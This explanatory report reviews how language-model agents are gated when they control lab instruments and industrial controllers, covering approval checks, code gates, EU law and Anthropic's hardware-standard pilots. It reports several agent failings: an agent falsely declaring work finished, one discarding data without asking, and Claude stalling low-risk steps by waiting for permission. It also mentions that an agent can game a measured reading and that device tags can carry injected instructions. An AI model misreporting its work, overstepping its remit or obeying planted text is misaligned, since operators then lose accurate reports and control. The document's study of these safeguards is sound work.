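where tₖ is the time of the last successful call and q rounds the model's output to a value that the controller accepts. The model needed a time τ to respond, so it worked from readings taken at tₖ − τ. If a call fails, the old value stays in force. The controller therefore follows a delayed, rounded and sometimes outdated version of what the model should have chosen.

Let δ be the total difference between the parameter in force and the ideal one. The resulting disturbance stays bounded if three conditions hold:

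- δ itself has a known upper bound.
- An error of δ changes the controller's command by at most L|δ|, where L is a fixed number. Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity.
- With the ideal parameter, the plant and its controller keep the effect of any bounded disturbance bounded. This property is called input-to-state stability.

Du and Chan present the argument as a template for designers, not a theorem, because each system still has to meet the conditions.

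A tank with one temperature T shows how it works. Suppose the controller moves the temperature towards the setpoint according to

dT/dt = −k(T − θ̂), with k = 0.1 per minute.

A setpoint error of δ changes the heating rate by k|δ|, so L is 0.1 per minute. Let e be the difference between the actual temperature and the one that the ideal setpoint would have produced. Subtracting the two equations gives de/dt = −ke + kδ, and therefore

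|e(t)| ≤ |e(0)| e^(−kt) + max |δ|.

The first term fades away. In the long run, the temperature is off by no more than the largest setpoint error.

Suppose the ideal setpoint moves by 0.2 °C per minute because the incoming material is changing, and the harness calls the model every five minutes.

| Source of error | Largest contribution to δ |
|---|---|
| The model takes 1 minute to respond | 0.2 °C |
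| The value stays in force for 5 minutes | 1.0 °C |
| One call fails, so the value stays for 5 more | 1.0 °C |
| The harness rounds to whole degrees | 0.5 °C |
| The model misjudges the setpoint | 1.0 °C |
| Total | 3.7 °C |

The tank's temperature can therefore be off by at most 3.7 °C. Calling the model more often would reduce this error more than finer rounding would.

The result changes if the model chooses the gain k instead of the setpoint. Suppose the setpoint is fixed at 80 °C and the model sends −0.1 instead of 0.1. The parameter error |δ| is only 0.2, but the controller pushes the temperature away from the setpoint, and a deviation of 1 °C grows to about 20 °C in half an hour. The second condition fails because the change in the command, |δ| × |T − 80|, grows with the deviation. Agents that adjust gains, as on the roll-to-roll line, therefore need a stability check as well as limits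 on the size of each change.

The first condition is the hardest to establish for a language model. Du and Chan write that nobody can yet bound a model's error in general, partly because it can be confident when it is wrong. A hard limit on setpoints can provide that bound. If the harness accepts only setpoints from 75 to 85 °C and the ideal one always lies in that range, δ cannot exceed 10 °C, even if the model picks numbers at random. As with the pump, a setpoint within the range may be safe for the equipment and still ruin the batch, and the harness should reject values outside the range instead of clipping them.

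### How much of this ran on real equipment

Most of the evidence comes from simulation. Vyas and Mercangöz timed 53 decisions on their real heaters and 148 on the twin. All the fault-handling runs in the 2026 study were simulated. In the roll-to-roll tests, a second simulation stood in for the real machine, although the paper's summary mentions a "lab-scale" system. Li and colleagues list hardware trials as future work. They also ran the simulated system slowly, and note that control becomes harder at production speeds.

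Some other tests used physical equipment. Du and Chan cite experiments in which GPT-4o controlled the climate of a greenhouse with living plants, a process slow enough to tolerate the delay. Xia's University of Stuttgart dissertation, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), describes prototypes for production systems. The prototypes depend on precise digital models and still need people in safety-critical conditions.

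Prototypes and testbeds do not show how such an agent would cope with years of sensor drift, repairs and undocumented changes on a plant in production. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that agents could start there as advisers, with no direct control. The operators' decisions would provide a record for judging the agent's proposals.

### What European law requires from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027. It covers assemblies with a drive system and at least one moving part, which would include a roll-to-roll line.

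The regulation's rules on AI depend on what the software does. It defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Software alone can be a safety component, but only if it performs such a function, is sold separately and would endanger people if it failed. The machine must also be able to run without it or with a normal component in its place.

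Makers of ordinary machinery have long been able to declare conformity themselves, but the new rules are stricter for some AI. An outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. The phrase clearly covers a component that keeps learning while in use, but it is less clear whether it covers a language model that nobody retrains after installation.

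An agent that only chooses setpoints would probably not be performing a safety function if a separate system can shut the machine down. It would be if the owner removed that system and relied on the agent to prevent overheating. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* argues that a file telling an agent how to operate a robot arm could itself count as a safety component if it limits the arm's speed.

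Adding an agent to an existing machine can be a "substantial modification" under the regulation. A digital change qualifies if the manufacturer had not planned for it and it creates a hazard, or increases a risk, that requires certain new protective measures.

The Machinery Regulation's starting date has changed once, when a 2023 correction moved it from 14 to 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' list of changes. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) called for postponing the cybersecurity requirements to December 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published in August, still gives 20 January 2027 for the regulation as a whole.

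The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, moves the main technical rules for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must write these rules so that they apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP explains that, until then, the general health and safety requirements apply in full and manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

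The regulation exempts machinery specially designed and built for research and meant for temporary use in laboratories, so it may not cover many of the laboratory set-ups described earlier. A one-off instrument built for a single research project might be exempt, but a pipetting robot sold as a standard product probably would not be.

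## A chemistry laboratory that limits what its agent may submit

The plant frameworks simulate a setting before using it. A chemistry laboratory at the University of Toronto uses a simpler arrangement for an instrument that can do less harm. A person approves a set of limits once, and ordinary software checks each of the agent's requests against them. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tested this arrangement in a search for the best way to make an organic dye.

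The reaction joins two molecules of p-toluidine into one molecule of the dye, 4,4′-dimethylazobenzene, and needs an oxidant. The agent proposed six oxidant systems at four doses each, plus four control wells. Chemists reviewed the design and prepared the 28 wells by hand.

The agent's job was to decide which well to measure next, submit it and interpret the result. The instrument separates the substances in a tiny injection of liquid, so that they leave a column one after another. One detector records how strongly each substance absorbs light at different wavelengths, and a mass spectrometer measures the mass of its ions. Interpreting the results takes some judgement, because a well can use up its starting material without making much dye. Two of the oxidant systems, both based on bleach, used up nearly all the p-toluidine but made far less dye than potassium permanganate did, so ranking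 the wells by how much starting material had disappeared would have favoured the wrong ones.

### One request through the checks

Before the campaign, the agent drafts the limits, which specify the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the permitted wells. The researcher approves them on one screen and separately switches on agent execution, much as Quailbot's operator has to enable changes to the microscope. After that, the agent needs no approval for individual injections.

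Suppose the agent asks to inject well E4, which contains permanganate at the highest dose. The request goes through these checks:

1. The agent service checks the arguments, the emergency stop, the execution switch, the campaign limits and whether the method meets the instrument's requirements.
2. The database service confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the user's project, then opens a measurement record.
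3. A program on the instrument's computer claims the instrument for this request. It also checks the list of approved methods, the queue and the state of the instrument.
4. The software polls the instrument immediately, in case the run failed to start.

| Check | An error it stops | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Agent service | A 21st injection when the limit is 20 | A permitted well that adds nothing, such as a fourth peroxide well after three without dye |
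| Database service | A well that nobody registered | A registered well that holds the wrong oxidant because of a pipetting mistake |
| Instrument's computer | A method that is not on the list | An approved method that suits the samples badly |
| Immediate polling | A run that never started | A normal run on a well with no usable sample |

An approved method distorted the peaks of substances that leave the column early, including p-toluidine, so their light absorption could not be measured reliably. This happened because the samples were about 86% acetonitrile, but the method started with a liquid containing only 5%. The distortion did not spoil the campaign's ranking of the wells, because the ranking used the mass signal of the dye, which leaves the column later.

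### Telling a failed sample from a failed reaction

Two wells, B2 and C4, never gave usable data. The agent could recognise this because the chemists had added the same amount of another substance, acetanilide, to every well after the reaction. The result for each well is the ratio of two peak areas,

R = A(dye) / A(acetanilide).

If half the liquid is lost during filtering, both areas halve and R stays the same. If the acetanilide peak is missing, the measurement gives no information about the dye. The agent flagged wells B2 and C4 as possible failed transfers and F2 as a poor-quality draw. Without the acetanilide, B2 and C4 could have been mistaken for conditions that make no dye, and a closed loop rarely rechecks false failures of this kind.

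The agent does not appear to have missed any failures of this kind, since OpenLab, the instrument maker's software, found an acetanilide peak in all 21 of the other reaction wells. But checking for acetanilide does not detect mistakes made before it is added. If a chemist had added 5 microlitres of oxidant instead of 20, the acetanilide peak would have looked normal, and R would have been accurate for a reaction run with too little oxidant.

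### What the checks refused

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled agent execution | 1 |

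All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. Each included an explanation, and the agent adjusted. For example, when execution was still off, it posted its request in the project's shared chat for the researcher to review. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

These refusals mostly prevented duplicates and collisions. The agent never tried to use an unapproved method or exceed the injection limit, so the campaign provides little evidence of how well those two checks work. Nobody used the emergency stop either. It blocks new submissions but does not interrupt an injection already running.

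The clearest weakness was that an approved campaign could be changed without a second approval. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly in the campaign record. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, 16 on wells not yet measured and four on repeats. The change did no harm, but the checks rely on the record, so an edit to the method or the injection volume could have taken effect the same way.

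After the last injection, the researcher asked for B2 and C4 again. The agent resubmitted B2, but the instrument's computer rejected the request because someone was operating the instrument directly. The log shows no further injection of C4. The checks only examine requests that the agent sends, so they would not detect one that it failed to send.

### How the ranking compared with a reference

Liu and colleagues integrated the same light-absorption data in OpenLab and compared the results with the agent's. The figures give each oxidant's best well as a percentage of E4.

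| Oxidant | Agent | OpenLab |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium permanganate | 100 | 100 |
| Oxone | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| TEMPO with bleach | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| TEMPOL with bleach | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Ammonium persulfate | 1.1 | Not detected |
| Hydrogen peroxide | 0.6 | Not detected |

Permanganate clearly won. With an uncertainty of about 13%, the next three are too close to rank.

The agent also identified the product correctly. Three chemists agreed with its reading of the spectra, and a sample of the dye that the team made separately gave the same signals. The agent used the isotope pattern as a further check. About 1.1% of carbon atoms are the heavier carbon-13, so a molecule with 14 carbons should have a second peak, one mass unit higher, at roughly 15% of the main one. In the weakest wells the pattern did not fit, which revealed an impurity under the dye's peak, so the agent reported those amounts as upper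 limits.

The agreement with OpenLab is evidence only that the agent read the data correctly, since both analyses used the same injections. In the agent's analysis, permanganate at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 equivalents gave 30%, 78%, 27% and 100% of the best result, and the OpenLab analysis showed the same odd dip at 2 equivalents. The dip could be real chemistry or a pipetting mistake. Each condition had only one well, so the only way to find out is to repeat the reaction.

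### Choosing wells on a budget

The live campaign could not show how good the agent is at choosing wells, because the researcher wanted every one measured. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed it 23 times with a simulated instrument that returned the stored data for each well the agent picked. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5, with a limit of between 1 and 28 injections.

The agent never identified E4 as the best well with one or two injections. It did so in two of three campaigns with four injections, and in all 14 campaigns with eight or more. A random choice of b of the 28 wells would include E4 with probability b/28, or 29% for eight wells. The agent typically reached E4 at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

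Random choice is a weak baseline, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. On this plate, a simple rule of measuring each oxidant's highest dose first would have reached E4 within six injections without a language model, although the rule would do worse where a lower dose is best.

The limit also changed how the agent searched. With enough injections for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached E4 only at the 21st. This was a single run, but it suggests that a generous limit can make an agent less selective. Whoever sets the limit should also say whether the aim is to find the best condition quickly or to map the whole plate.

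### A gate for code that the agent writes itself

The Toronto agent chooses from a short list of actions. At Duke University, an agent writes whole control programs for an ion trap, which holds charged atoms in electric fields so that lasers can manipulate them. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, describe the gate between those programs and the hardware:

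1. A text screen rejects programs that contain known dangerous commands.
2. A simulator runs the program and lists every frequency, voltage and pulse it would send.
3. Ordinary code compares each value with the limits for that device.
4. If everything passes, the gate issues a token that is valid once, for exactly that program.

A person issues the tokens for risky actions and for instruments that the simulator does not cover. The agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms.

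The simulator can follow only one path through a program, because its simulated light detector always returns zero. If a program doubles the laser power whenever it measures light, for example, the simulation never reaches that command. The gate therefore rejects programs whose actions depend on a measurement, but only if the text screen detects them.

The team attacked its own gate with 1,932 scripts on a second machine, which was at the University of Maryland and had no trapped ions at the time. The gate blocked every attempt to command a value above a configured limit, including values that built up over a loop. It also approved all 631 realistic calibration programs. By the 3/n rule used earlier, the false refusal rate is below about 0.5% if the programs an agent writes in daily use resemble the test set.

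Some disguised code got past the text screen, and the simulator does not reproduce every feature of the hardware. It is also unclear whether the gate blocks unlisted devices. Wang and colleagues write that it does, but their test results show unlisted channels passing.

The gate stores its approvals so that it doesn't have to simulate the same program again. If someone lowers a voltage limit from 8 to 5, a program approved under the old limit can still run until the operator cancels its approval by hand. The configuration would then show a value that is not in force, as with the minimum step at the New York beamline.

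The gate does not check whether a program makes scientific sense. The agent built a calibration sequence in five stages and needed advice on only one of them. It struggled more with a later task, cancelling magnetic noise from the mains supply, though none of its mistakes broke a hardware limit. It repeatedly declared that it had finished when a better approach was still available, and the operator had to spot fitting errors that would have overstated the result.

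When the team later asked the model the same questions in a new conversation, it answered them correctly. Wang and colleagues suspect that a long conversation makes the model more likely to continue with its current approach, though their evidence comes from only one campaign. They suggest that a poor fit should automatically trigger a review in a new conversation.

### Operator approval at a particle accelerator

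At the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, more than 40 beamlines depend on one electron beam, and losing it means at least 30 minutes of lost time. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent there that can read the accelerator's data freely but needs an operator's approval for every change.

The agent runs on a framework called Osprey. It writes a complete plan before it acts, and the operator can approve, edit or reject each step (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, *Osprey*, 2025). Software also checks the generated code before it runs. A facility can set limits on each control channel and list the channels that the agent may change.

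In the main demonstration, an operator asked the agent to vary the gaps of the magnets that produce the X-rays while measuring the size of the beam. The operator sensibly limited each magnet to the range it had covered in the previous three days. The scan took about an hour, and the preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours. But this is a single success with no count of errors, so it cannot show how often the agent would get such a task right.

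The accelerator has more than 230,000 control channels, many with cryptic names that go back decades. In *From Natural Language to Control Signals*, Hellert, Agladze and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that finds channels from a plain-language description. It averaged 93% accuracy on 104 queries written with accelerator physicists. The tool cannot return a channel that does not exist, but it can return the wrong one. A limit check will not catch this mistake if the value is normal for the wrong channel, and an operator may not recognise the name.

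The Advanced Photon Source uses Osprey more cautiously. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) report that the agent there mostly reads data. When it does operate equipment, it runs an existing measurement routine and does not write the steps itself. Osprey cannot yet stop two agents from adjusting the same part of the accelerator at once, and Du and colleagues expect this limitation to matter more as agents gain more freedom.

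### How narrow the limits should be

How much freedom an agent should have depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. A badly chosen well in Toronto wastes roughly 15 minutes and a fifth of a microlitre of sample, so one approval for the whole campaign is reasonable. Asking an operator each time is justified for magnet settings, because a wrong one can interrupt dozens of experiments.

Narrow limits can also block improvements. At Duke, the operator asked for a faster way to cool the ions, and the agent replaced its series of separate laser pulses with continuous cooling. This shortened the step from about 80 milliseconds to 19, with similar results. A list of approved routines that contained only the pulsed version would have prevented the change.

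The Toronto agent could not have switched to a better method during its campaign, even if it had noticed the solvent mismatch. This restriction is scientifically justified because peak areas are comparable only within one method, so switching halfway would have made the earlier wells useless for the ranking. The agent should instead be able to propose a new method, wait for approval and measure the affected wells again.

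That requires a proper way to change the limits. The Toronto researchers had none, so they bypassed the approval step within 20 minutes of using it. A better system would treat every change as a new version that someone has to approve, and cancel any permission granted under the old one. This would also fix the outdated approvals at Duke.

Wang and colleagues plan to tighten their text screen by replacing its list of forbidden commands with a list of permitted ones. The screen would then block unfamiliar code by default, but it would also reject some legitimate programs, and people would have to maintain the list.

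Such a list can still be wrong. Suppose three lasers, each limited to 40 milliwatts, feed one beam. If an optical component tolerates only 100 milliwatts, three permitted settings can together destroy it. The Duke gate will enforce a combined limit only if someone has written one. For an instrument method, a trial run can expose some of these oversights. If the Toronto team had first run p-toluidine in the same solvent as the samples, the distorted peak would have been visible before anyone approved the method.

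Some rules may be better left to people. On the sputtering machine, Penkov and colleagues kept the limits on film thickness and run time as written policy for the operator to apply. The operator can make an exception for an unusual mirror, but has to remember the limits.

Liu and colleagues want their agent to choose the next reaction as well as the next measurement. The present checks would not be enough for that. They control access to the instrument but do not assess chemical hazards, so a dangerous combination of reagents could pass all of them. The team suggests adding a hazard assessment before a person approves the campaign.

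## A shared standard for connecting agents to hardware: the first pilots

The Toronto and Duke teams wrote checks for their own instruments, and most other laboratories would have to write theirs from scratch. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common way to describe a device to an agent and let the agent operate it. Laboratories and manufacturers have to apply for access. The first results come from Anthropic and its partners, all of which have an interest in the standard's success.

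### Where the limits come from and what enforces them

MHS is built around a standard driver. Anthropic describes two basic kinds of command, reads (such as "get temperature") and writes (such as "set temperature"). Each device also announces itself in a common format, so agents and other devices can find it without a custom translator.

An agent also needs facts that the commands don't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm. The user adds these to the driver as tags in ordinary language, either by writing them or by answering an agent's questions. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. TNW gives the example of limits on a robot arm's speed and angles. The agent reads the file, then sends commands through the Model Context Protocol, a command line or a code file.

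The driver enforces the device's limits. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), an account by one of the pilot companies, explains that MHS applies a device's declared bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, whatever the model does. However, these limits are only as good as the information the user supplied, and Anthropic's announcement describes no separate check of the reference file. If an agent interviews the user and misunderstands an answer, the same mistake could end up in both the limit and the agent's understanding of the device. A second person should compare the file with the manufacturer's manual and then, with the device in a safe state, send a command just past each limit to check that the limit holds.

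That test would also show whether the driver refuses an out-of-range value or clips it, which Anthropic's announcement leaves open.

### Relocking a laser at QuEra

QuEra builds quantum computers that use lasers to control individual atoms. Feedback keeps each laser locked to an exact frequency. A knock or electrical noise can shift a laser into a different mode, another wavelength at which it runs stably. The fine controls may then hold it at that wrong wavelength. This failure is silent because the lock signal still shows the laser as locked. Recovery requires sweeping a coarser control and then checking the wavelength against an absolute reference.

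Claude wrote a recovery program by experimenting on a test laser through MHS. *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the partners' accounts by the IT company noze, describes a cycle of four roles, each filled by a new instance of the model. One instance proposed an improvement, one changed the program, one ran it on the laser and one read the log. The cycle ran hundreds of times overnight.

The finished program reads the instruments, identifies the kind of disturbance and applies the matching recovery. It reports success only if both the lock signal and the wavelength are right. QuEra tested it 100 times on each of seven kinds of disturbance, without indicating to the program which kind had occurred.

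| Method | Success | Time per recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist at the bench | Not reported | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Hand-written script | 58% | About 150 seconds |
| Claude's program, during development | 96% | About 6 seconds |
| Claude's program, final test | 99.3% (695 of 700) | 0.9 to 14 seconds |

The 58% figure comes from noze, which doesn't give the number of trials, and it is unclear whether the old script faced the same mix of disturbances. Four specialists spent several months writing that script according to noze, but two to three weeks according to the press release from QuEra (2026). The old script copied a person's steps in a fixed order, whereas Claude's program is a decision tree that adjusts only the controls that matter. The specialists might also have produced a decision tree if they had been able to run hundreds of trials overnight. The comparison therefore doesn't separate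 the model's contribution from the benefit of automated access to the laser.

QuEra traces all five misses to one condition of the test equipment. If they all occurred with the same kind of disturbance, the success rate for that kind was 95%, and a laboratory where it is the main disturbance should expect about that rate. The program did not report success in any of the five misses. With no false reports of success in 700 trials, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.4% for the rate of such reports. The laser also changed mode by itself 43 times during the pilot, and the software recovered it every time.

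People set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof. A laser specialist stopped the agent more than once from pursuing something that looked right but was not. According to noze, Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware, and it often waited for permission before low-risk actions, which left some experiments paused overnight.

QuEra then had the agent tune 12 feedback parameters that determine how steadily the laser holds its frequency. QuEra reports that noise fell fivefold, while noze reports a drop from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts, or about tenfold. The figures may differ because they describe different measurements. Before the tuning, the laser lost its frequency lock 1.6 times an hour. Afterward, it held the lock throughout a 19-hour test, compared with about 30 losses expected at the old rate.

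Better evidence comes from an instrument that played no part in the tuning. This check was necessary because an agent that optimises one reading can improve that reading without improving the laser. On the separate instrument, the agent's settings performed as well as a specialist's at most frequencies. Near 220 kilohertz, the specialist's settings had left a resonance that made the laser noisier than it would have been with no lock. The instruments a specialist normally watches don't show this resonance. The agent suppressed it about a thousandfold.

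### Bubbles at Genentech

The biotechnology company Genentech used MHS for the BCA assay, which measures the total protein in a sample. The equipment was a pipetting robot, a robotic arm and a plate reader, which measures how much light each well absorbs. Claude had to choose how fast the robot would draw and dispense water and a solution of the protein albumin. Claude compared its transfers with an expert's on the same plate.

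Claude settled on speeds of about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for albumin, which Genentech's automation experts found reasonable for their equipment. The root-mean-square error was 0.016 for water and 0.181 for albumin, about 11 times larger. Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a tip or got the liquid level wrong.

Claude did not cope with bubbles, which form easily in thick protein solutions. They change the volume drawn, disrupt the level sensor and distort the final light reading. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Claude mistook the resulting errors for software failures and retried in the same well with different parameters, which made more foam. After people explained the cause, it moved to a clean well and mixed less for the rest of the run. The team saved the lesson in instructions for later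 runs.

A driver limit would probably not have prevented this, because an ordinary pipetting command can produce foam. A simple rule in the harness could stop work on a well after two failed attempts and request an image of the liquid.

### Six faults at Carnegie Mellon

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected a pipetting robot, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras, which were spread over three computers with incompatible interfaces. The arm took its instructions from files placed in a monitored folder, and the plate reader had only an on-screen interface designed for people. Writing the drivers and coordination software took about eight hours. A typical vendor installation takes several weeks, though this is a comparison with common practice rather than with a second team doing the same job.

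The researchers then created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved. That result is still compatible with a miss rate as high as about 39%, by the calculation used earlier for the pipetting rules. The choice of faults is a bigger limitation than their number, because each fault was present before the run started and could be detected by a sensor or status check. The system would not have blocked a plate of the right shape that held the wrong dilutions.

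The team used the system to measure how a signal changes with concentration. In the first run, the highest concentration, 200 micrograms per millilitre, saturated the measurement, and the fitted curve had an R² below 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit). The agent discarded the plate, lowered the top concentration to 100 and accepted the next result without asking anyone. Repeating the run was a sensible response to saturation, but an agent that repeats every poor fit can also discard correct data that contradict the expected curve. The log should record each rejected plate and the reason for its rejection.

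Anthropic says these experiments ran about three times faster than before. The published comparison does not include an error rate for either method, so it does not show whether accuracy changed.

### Shared instrument state at Janelia and Tetsuwan

MHS began in a project by the neuroscientist Arco Bast at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. A microscope there used to need seven programs from different vendors, which the user had to start in a fixed order. MHS replaces them with a single dictionary of current values in the computer's shared memory, which any connected program can read. Virginie Ruetten, who uses the microscope, reports from experience rather than a controlled comparison that adding a camera now takes minutes instead of days.

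A shared dictionary can prevent two programs from holding different values for the same setting, but it also makes the source of each value important. If a driver enters the requested exposure time before the camera has accepted it, every program will use the same number, which may be wrong. Separate entries for the setpoint and the readback would avoid this.

Tetsuwan Scientific, which makes laboratory automation software, connected MHS to its ResearchOS platform to study pollution in a Californian creek by copying and counting DNA. The platform's protocols don't name particular machines. A scientist can write "spin at 15,000 rpm for five minutes", and the software finds a suitable centrifuge and converts the value into that machine's settings.

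The conversion needs care because the force on the sample also depends on the radius of the rotor. In multiples of gravity, it is

F = 1.118 × 10⁻⁵ × r × n²,

where r is the radius in centimetres and n the speed in revolutions per minute. At 15,000 rpm, a rotor with a radius of 8 centimetres gives about 20,100 times gravity and one of 10 centimetres about 25,200. If the software preserves the speed and changes the centrifuge, the force rises by 25% although the setpoint, the readback and the unit all match the request. A protocol meant to run on different machines should state the force.

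When a camera detected bubbles in a tube, Tetsuwan's system did better than Claude had at Genentech. It looked for other connected devices and proposed in a Slack message to spin the tube gently in a centrifuge, so a person could consider the idea first.

Tetsuwan also used 9,143 dispenses to predict how precisely its equipment would deliver repeated volumes. Its predictions were about 12% more accurate than the manufacturer's specification and were closer in 31 of 45 comparisons. The reported p-value is about 0.001, but a two-sided sign test gives 0.016 if the other 14 comparisons all favored the specification. Several ties among those 14 could explain the difference.

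### When the agent writes a script and then leaves

QuEra's recovery program runs without a language model. Anthropic describes the same approach in another laser test, where Claude repeatedly made an adjustment and watched the beam through a camera, then put what it had learned into a script that aligns the laser with one command. Other pilots keep an agent involved. At the University of Washington, an agent watches DNA-copying reactions and stops them at the right moment, and QuEra's tuning procedure still uses a language model.

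A fixed script sends the same commands whenever it gets the same readings, so its test results still apply when it runs next month. A live agent may respond slightly differently to the same readings, and a new model version can change its behaviour further. Engineers can also read the script, compare versions and go back to an old one. The script runs much faster than the agent because it doesn't wait for a model to reason at each step.

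However, the script can respond only to situations it already covers. QuEra criticises its old hand-written script for this, and the criticism also applies to Claude's script, though it covers more situations. Suppose engineers replace an optical filter and the spacing between the laser's modes changes. The script might sweep by the old amount and stop at the wrong mode. The wavelength check would detect this, and the script would not report success. But if the wavelength reference had drifted far enough, the script would confirm the wrong mode every time.

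Engineers should therefore repeat the fault tests after any change to the hardware, and the script should call a person or an agent when it cannot confirm success. Changes to the script also need control. QuEra's *Teaching AI Helpers the House Rules* describes guidance files for agents, stored beside the code, that list what needs human approval, which commands validate a change and what evidence to attach. The rules are stricter for code closer to the hardware. An agent can still overlook a written rule, so the code repository should reject any change that lacks the evidence.

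### Two designs with more detail about each value

Two other proposals from 2026 give more detail about how agents and instruments should exchange values. LAP, the instrument protocol that Zhu and colleagues designed because the Model Context Protocol lacks units, covers everything from reserving an instrument to recording a result. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) concentrates on the tool call. Its server, NUANCE-MCP, gives an agent 30 functions for operating an electron microscope.

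| | LAP | NUANCE-MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Standard unit codes in every result | Stated in each function's schema |
| Ranges | In a signed description of the instrument | The server checks them before each call |
| Uncertainty | Part of every result | Not part of the input schema |
| Human permission | A token tied to one task and its parameters, for hazardous or irreversible actions | Left to separate procedures |
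| Confirmation of execution | Task status, then a signed result with a calibration reference | The returned result, plus status reports for long analyses |
| Testing | None; LAP is a design | Simulated microscope only |

LAP uses a token to confirm that a person allowed an action, and a separate result record to confirm that the action happened. It also has task states for a safety hold, a fault and a wait for a sample, so an agent can tell a paused instrument from a finished one.

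The uncertainty in the result helps a harness determine whether a readback contradicts a setpoint. Suppose the agent asks for 60.0 °C and the sensor reads 59.2 °C. If the sensor's standard uncertainty is 0.5 °C, the gap of 0.8 °C is within two uncertainties and could be measurement error. If the uncertainty is 0.1 °C, the same gap is eight uncertainties and something is probably wrong.

NUANCE-MCP rejects unknown argument names and values outside the permitted range. The agent receives an error message with the name of the failed argument and the reason, and the call never reaches the microscope. The 120 software tests that involved no language model passed every time. Of 15 further tests with a model, 12 to 15 passed, depending on the run.

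Its ranges have to be wide because scientists do different kinds of work. Exposure time, for example, can be from 0.001 to 60 seconds. If an agent needs a 50-millisecond exposure but sends 50 where the function expects seconds, the value is within the allowed range and the exposure is a thousand times too long. At a constant beam current, the sample also receives a thousand times the intended electron dose. The schema states the unit, but if the call carries only a number, the server cannot detect that the model used the wrong unit. LAP's unit codes would help most if they were required in requests as well as results.

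Default values are another weak point because a schema can fill in an argument the agent leaves out, and the call then succeeds with a setting nobody chose for that experiment. The server should return every value it used, including defaults, and require the agent to explicitly set any value that could damage a sample. Dos Reis and Dravid call their method "bounded execution" rather than safety, and don't intend it to replace interlocks, models of beam damage or operator approval.

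### What SiLA 2 and OPC UA LADS already provided

Standards for connecting software to laboratory equipment have existed for years. SiLA 2, an open standard from 2018, lets software find instruments on a network, read a typed description of their commands and track the progress of long operations. The LADS extension to OPC UA, an industrial communication standard, describes laboratory devices and their functions, programs, results and operating states.

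These standards work well when a programmer has already decided which commands to send. A search for laser materials across laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka used software that controls devices through SiLA 2. The laboratories made and tested more than 1,000 candidates and identified 21 top performers. But Zhu and colleagues point out that the teams still had to build custom connections between the sites.

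LAP's developers say SiLA 2 has no way to reserve an instrument, state the physical safety limits of each function or attach a structured uncertainty to a result. They also consider LADS too dependent on templates to support new procedures composed during a run. They are arguing for their own protocol, which is designed to run on top of SiLA 2, not replace it. Noze considers the main novelty of MHS to be a device description written for a language model to read. A laboratory that already has SiLA 2 drivers could probably keep them and add that description.

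### Objections at the launch

When noze reviewed MHS two days after the launch, the specification, licence and security model were not public, and there was no set of tests to check whether a driver followed the standard. So outsiders could not judge how the limits work or whether a faulty driver could bypass them. Anthropic says the preview is meant to develop safety evaluations with a small group, and that it will publish the findings when it makes the standard open source. That order is reasonable, but until then a laboratory has to test each driver itself.

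noze also objects that isolating the software cannot contain a physical mistake. An agent confined to a virtual machine can still crash a microscope lens if it has permission to move the stage. The limits in the driver and approval by people have to do that work. Anthropic also says that it is preparing further protections against deliberate misuse, which it has not yet described in detail.

The tags could create a security problem because a language model reads them as text. Someone who can edit a device's description could insert a false limit or an instruction to the agent. The risk grows if agents discover devices across a network. LAP's signed descriptions would reveal later tampering, though a signature doesn't show that the original text was correct.

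Some facilities don't let their instrument computers connect to outside networks, which rules out a model that runs in the cloud. MHS works with any model, so these facilities could use a local one, as dos Reis and Dravid do. But the pilots used Claude, and the results may not hold for a smaller local model.

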